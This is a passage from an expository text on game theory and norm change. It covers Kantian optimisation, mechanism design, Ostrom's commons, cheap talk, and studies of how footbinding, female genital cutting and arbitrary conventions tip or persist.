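At 4 and 12 hours, neither farmer would want to scale both numbers up or down, and this pattern is Pareto-efficient. Roemer (2018) states a general theorem that such patterns are Pareto-efficient in strictly monotone games, where more effort by one person always helps the others or always hurts them.

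The proof is short if effort helps others and everyone contributes something. Suppose some other pattern of effort were better for somebody and worse for nobody. Divide each person's effort in that pattern by their present effort, and multiply everyone's present effort by the highest of these ratios. The person with the highest ratio now works exactly as much as in the other pattern, and everyone else works at least as much. If anybody works more than in the other pattern, the person with the highest ratio is better off than she would be there, and so better off than at present. She would have wanted the rescaling. If nobody works more, the rescaling produces the other pattern itself, and whoever gains from that pattern would have wanted it. Either way, the present pattern was not a Kantian equilibrium.

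An efficient outcome can leave some people worse off. The small farm gets 8 units under Kantian optimisation and 9.5 without it, so its owner has a reason to object. Grillo (2026) avoids this by redefining what it means to act alike, so that different people's actions are alike if together they divide the gains from cooperation equally or proportionally. Everyone then does better than in the Nash equilibrium.

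Kantian optimisers also do not always cooperate fully. Tanya and Cinque would both stay silent when a lone defector gets 5. But if a lone defector got 8, each would prefer that both stay silent with a probability of three-quarters, choosing independently, because each would then get 3.25 on average instead of 3.

Roemer (2019), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, stresses that he leaves people's preferences as they are and changes how they optimise. That makes the theory demanding, because a farmer who expects her neighbour to clear the canal can still save effort by leaving it to him, whereas one who expects her neighbour to sow early gains by doing the same. If one of the two equal farms works two hours on the canal and the other works one, the first gets 1 unit and the second gets 2.5. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2017), in *Experiment-Inspired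 Comments on John Roemer's Theory of Cooperation*, examine the parts that solidarity and trust play in the theory. In the canal example, complete trust would not be enough, because the farmers would also have to be willing to pass up the extra gain.

### Designing the rules

Reformers can also change people's incentives without changing how they reason. Game theorists usually take the rules as given and predict the outcome, but in mechanism design they start with the outcome they want and look for rules under which self-interested people will produce it. This is difficult mainly because the right outcome often depends on facts that only the participants know, and they may misreport them.

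Suppose three households consider digging a well that costs 12 units, which they would split equally.

| Household | Value of the well | Share of the cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

The well would do 2 units more good than it costs, but a majority would vote against it. If the village instead asked each household for its net gain and added up the answers, household 1 would exaggerate its gain and the others their losses.

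Edward Clarke proposed a solution in 1971. The village digs the well if the reported gains add up to more than zero, and any household whose report changes the decision pays a charge equal to what the others lose by the change. The other two households' reports add up to −3, so without household 1 there would be no well. Household 1 therefore pays 3 units and keeps a gain of 2. Neither of the others changes the decision, so neither pays.

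Under this rule, no household can do better than to tell the truth, whatever the others report, so none needs to trust or predict the others. Household 1 would still pay 3 if it claimed a gain of 50, and it would lose the well if it claimed less than 3. If its true gain were only 2, it could get the well by exaggerating, but it would pay 3 for something worth 2.

But the rule has two drawbacks. The village has to send the 3 units somewhere other than households 2 and 3, because those households could otherwise collect more by exaggerating their losses. The two households also end up worse off than they would be without the well, so they would stay out of the scheme if they could.

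Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that problems of this kind are sometimes unavoidable. Their theorem concerns one seller, who owns an object, and one buyer. Each knows privately what the object is worth to them, and the two values are independent. Each value can lie anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap, so that either person might value the object more. The theorem states that no rules for trading can meet all these conditions:

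- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and not otherwise;
- following the rules honestly is a best reply for both;
- neither expects to lose by taking part;
- nobody else has to put in money.

All the conditions but the last are easy to meet together. Suppose the two trade whenever the buyer's stated value is higher than the seller's, the buyer pays the seller's stated value, and the seller receives the buyer's. Neither can improve their price by lying, so both tell the truth. But if the object is worth 60 to the buyer and 45 to the seller, the buyer pays 45 and the seller receives 60, so a third party has to supply the other 15.

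Without that money, some good trades will fail. Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, the two trade at the price halfway between them. The buyer bids low and the seller asks high, each to get a better price. In one equilibrium, they trade only if the object is worth at least 25 more to the buyer than to the seller, so a buyer who values it at 60 never trades with a seller who values it at 45. On average they realise about 84% of the possible gains, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no rules meeting the last three conditions can do better in this case.

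The theorem therefore shows that no procedure can guarantee that two people will find every bargain that would benefit both. It does not show that bargaining usually fails, and the loss from missed bargains shrinks quickly in markets with many buyers and sellers, because each has little influence on the price. The theorem also does not apply if the designer of the procedure can force people to take part, as a government can with a tax, but then the designer has to want a good result and know enough to recognise one.

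### Commons that their users govern

The people who live under a rule often know more about their situation than an outside designer does. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people use this knowledge to manage fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had kept a shared resource productive, some of them for centuries, without a government taking it over or anyone dividing it into private property. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin a shared resource unless one of these happened.

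The fishers of Alanya, on the Turkish coast, used to quarrel over the best fishing spots, sometimes violently. After about ten years of trial and error, they had a system that worked. Every September, they list the eligible fishers and the usable sites, which are far enough apart that the nets don't interfere, and draw lots for the starting places. Each fisher then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, because the fish migrate. Everyone gets a turn at the best sites. Enforcing the rule takes little effort, because anyone who takes a good site out of turn will meet the fisher whose day it is, who has good reason to object.

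Ostrom found that long-lasting systems shared several features. It was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and most users could help to change them. Users watched one another or employed monitors who answered to them. A first offence usually brought only a small penalty, and repeated offences brought larger ones. Users could settle disputes cheaply, and governments let them run their own affairs. In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies and found that the evidence generally supported these principles.

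Since Ostrom chose many of the cases because they had lasted, they do not show how often users succeed. She also described failures, such as Bodrum, elsewhere on the Turkish coast, where small boats competed with trawlers and charter boats and the fishers did not develop a similar system. Agreeing on rules and keeping to them is hard when users are numerous, have different interests or expect to leave soon. And a community can manage its pasture well for its members while keeping poorer neighbours out. But Ostrom's cases refute the claim that people who share a resource cannot avoid overusing it without an outside authority.

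### Talking before choosing

Sometimes people need only a way to change at the same time, not new rules. The simplest way is to talk, though one might expect little effect from what economists call "cheap talk", which is free and binds nobody.

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross, 1992) tests whether communication helps players reach a better outcome. In one game, two players each chose between a safe option worth 800 points whatever the other did and a risky one worth 1,000 points if both chose it and nothing otherwise. The risky option has the higher expected score only for a player who is more than 80% sure that the other will choose it too. When players could not communicate, almost all pairs ended up with 800 points each. When one player could announce a choice in advance, about half the pairs reached 1,000. When both could, about nine in ten did.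 A player who makes the only announcement is still unsure how the other will respond, but matching announcements reassure both players.

In another of their games, which added a cooperative option, players reached the better equilibrium more often when one player made announcements, but announcements by both did not reliably reduce failures.

Talk should help less in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where Tanya wants Cinque to believe that she will stay silent, whether or not she plans to. Even there, David Sally found in his 1995 review of several decades of experiments that discussion raised cooperation by around 40 percentage points, perhaps because people dislike breaking promises. But people trying to leave an old custom usually can't talk to everyone involved, as two players in a laboratory easily can.

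### How footbinding ended

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years. When a girl was six to eight, her mother bent her smaller toes under the foot and wrapped it tightly to stop it growing. The pain lasted for years, many women could barely walk, and perhaps one girl in ten died. China's Manchu rulers tried and failed to abolish the practice in 1665 and 1847. Later, it disappeared within a generation. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919.

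In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that families who practised footbinding were stuck in the worse equilibrium of a coordination game. Parents bound their daughters' feet so that the girls could marry well. Even parents who opposed the custom followed it, because a family that gave it up alone would have spoiled its daughters' chances of a good marriage.

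In 1874 missionaries in China founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons was essential because it guaranteed that the daughters would have men to marry. The missionaries took the idea of a pledge from American temperance campaigners, and Chinese reformers later adopted it. A society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The reformers also told people that the rest of the world did not bind women's feet, and explained the harm it did.

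Mackie uses a diagram to show how pledges and persuasion work together. The following figures illustrate it by showing how much a family benefits from each choice, depending on how many other families have stopped binding. Binding becomes a little more valuable as others stop, because it sets a family apart.

| Share of other families who do not bind | Binding, before campaign | Not binding, before campaign | Binding, after campaign | Not binding, after campaign |
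|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −6 | −1 | −4 |
| 20% | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

If 30% of families take the pledge before the campaign, they each get a payoff of 0, the same as when every family practised footbinding. They would do better in a larger group, so they have a reason to recruit. Each could still gain 1.5 units by breaking the pledge, but the damage to a family's honour from breaking a public promise discourages this. Other families have no reason to stop binding until more than 40% have stopped. The campaign then lowers this tipping point to 20% by making binding less attractive and natural feet more attractive. Since 30% have already stopped, the remaining families now do better to stop too.

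If Mackie is right, a campaign can change many minds without changing what anybody does, until the custom suddenly collapses. He therefore advises reformers to measure their progress by people's attitudes.

The anthropologist Hill Gates thought instead that footbinding declined because factory goods replaced the textiles that girls with bound feet had made at home. Almost none of the women in her surveys remembered any campaign against the practice. Mackie replied that the societies could have influenced villages indirectly, and that the two explanations are compatible. That is possible, but if most villagers never heard of a pledge, pledges cannot be what allowed them to act together. The speed of the change fits a convention well, but the evidence that pledges caused the change is weaker.

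### From footbinding to female genital cutting

Mackie thought the same reasoning applied to female genital cutting, which can cause severe pain, infection, infertility and death. In a 1980 survey of Somali university students, 60% of the women said the practice should end, but 66% planned to have it done to their daughters. UC San Diego's *It takes a village or 10* reports his view that parents do it because they love their daughters, and will stop for the same reason. He predicted that joint pledges would help. In 1998 he learned that villagers in Senegal, starting with Malicounda, had invented such pledges without knowing of his article. Development agencies then spent millions of dollars a year on programmes that ended in public declarations.

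Efferson, Vogt and colleagues pointed out in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm* (2015) that nobody had clearly shown that female genital cutting was a coordination norm. In their simple version of the theory, a successful marriage gives a family *b* units of benefit, cutting takes away *c*, and a marriage succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. When the share of families that cut is above (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*), each family does better by cutting, so the rest will take it up. Below that share, the families that cut will give it up. So a community should end up with nearly every family cutting or hardly any.

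They tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Asking parents was unreliable because they might say what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. But families there put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Photographers photographed the feet of about 2,300 girls who were starting school, and doctors asked the girls about cutting during their usual medical examination. One community had a rate of 100%. The others were spread between the extremes, with no gap between communities that cut and communities that did not.

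A community could contain two groups that marry only among themselves, one that cuts and one that does not. Efferson and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring the attitudes of 2,260 adults. Two norms should have produced two clusters of attitudes, but they found only one. They also asked families whether they would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice, and in every community some said they would and others said they would not.

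A community changing from one norm to the other would also have an intermediate rate for a while. But if such changes are quick, as Mackie's theory predicts, it would be a strange coincidence to find nearly all the communities in the middle of one. The data are strong evidence against a simple coordination trap in Gezira. They do not show that marriage prospects are irrelevant there, or that Mackie was wrong about China or Senegal. Efferson told the journalist Rasha Dewedar that the study had not tested any programmes, so it could not show which worked better.

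The results raise a problem for public declarations. Vogt told the University of Zurich that a declaration may attract only families already inclined to stop, while the remaining families have private reasons for cutting that have little to do with their neighbours.

### When a minority can tip the rest

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) studied how many people it takes to overturn a convention. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the players met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and tried to give it the same name. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used the same alternative.

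In the five groups where the confederates made up at most 21% of the group, only about 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the five where they made up 25% or more, at least 72% were. In one comparison, a single additional confederate made the difference between the new name failing to spread and succeeding.

Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% figure is not universal. In their model, the minority must be larger when people remember more past rounds. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) also emphasises the pattern of contacts between people. The players also had no attachment to the old name, since one name was as good as another.

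Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, gave people a reason to want change. Their 1,020 participants formed 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue, but over time each came to earn more by choosing green. Players who failed to match their partner paid a penalty, which was larger for those who chose the rarer colour. If *b* is the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and *p* is the highest penalty, the tipping point is

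0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*.

If the penalty is five times the benefit, 40% must switch before the rest have a reason to follow; if it is two and a half times, 30% must. The model predicted that groups would switch to green on their own if the tipping point was below 35%, and would stay with blue if it was much higher, even though everyone would be better off with green. This was right for 96% of the groups. When participants could set the penalties themselves, they set them too high, and the bad norm lasted.

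Group loyalty can prevent tipping. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues ran a coordination game with groups of Republicans and groups of Democrats around the 2020 American election. Once a group had a norm, the researchers paid half its members to choose the other option. When the options were neutral symbols, most of the remaining members followed, and the change reached 69% of its maximum possible spread. When the options were pictures of a triumphant Trump and a triumphant Biden, the change did not spread at all. The payoffs were the same in both cases, but groups with the political pictures kept disagreeing and losing money.

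When people differ in how readily they will change, it also matters whom reformers persuade. Suppose ten families will each give up a custom once enough of the others have done so. The numbers they require are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9, and a programme can persuade any three of them to stop unconditionally. If it persuades the three most willing, the change stops there, because the next family needs four others to have stopped. If it persuades the three most reluctant, the families that need one, two or three others will stop too, and then so will the rest. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, in *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, prove that recruiting the most willing never spreads a change further than recruiting at random, and often spreads it less. Because the most reluctant people are in practice also the hardest to persuade, the paper recommends a representative sample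 as the more robust choice. It also shows that some populations have no tipping point, even though everyone in them tends to follow a large enough majority.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) sorts attempts to change norms by whether they address what people value for its own sake, their material payoffs or their dealings with others. To choose among these approaches, a reformer needs to know what people would do if everyone else changed. The Palanpur farmers would keep sowing early if others did, so they need a date and some assurance that others will keep to it. Commuters would go back to their cars once the roads were clear, so a joint pledge would probably not last without a charge for driving or some other change in the rules.

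Comparing what people do with what they privately want also helps. If an anonymous survey finds that most people dislike a custom and overestimate its support, publishing the result may be enough, as it was for some of the men in Riyadh. If neighbours with similar marriage prospects follow different practices, as in Gezira, the reformer should find out why each family does what it does before organising a declaration. And if the custom has become a sign of belonging to one group, it may be better for members of that group to lead the change.

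When people comply because leaving would hurt them, a reformer who asks them to leave first is asking them to accept that harm. The reformer can instead reduce the harm so that fewer people have to change together, as happened among the armed households when weapons did less damage. In the formula of Andreoni and colleagues, too, a lower penalty brings the tipping point closer.

The removal test matters because reducing a different harm can make a bad order harder to change. In the simple model of genital cutting, the share of families who must stop before the rest will follow is (*b* − *c*)/(2*b*), where *b* is the benefit of marrying over staying single and *c* is the harm of cutting. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, the share is 30%. If a milder form of cutting lowers *c* to 1, the share rises to 45%, because families have less to gain by stopping. If women can support themselves, so that *b*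 falls to 5 while *c* stays at 4, the share is only 10%. If *b* is less than *c*, no family has a reason to cut.

*A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2025) studies female genital cutting in Somalia, where a milder form has almost completely replaced the most severe one. It shows that a milder practice can be a step towards abandoning a custom or can become the new norm, depending on how the social penalties compare with what people gain by changing. The milder form may still be worth promoting because it spares girls some of the injury, but reformers who also want the practice to end will have to make it safer for families to refuse.
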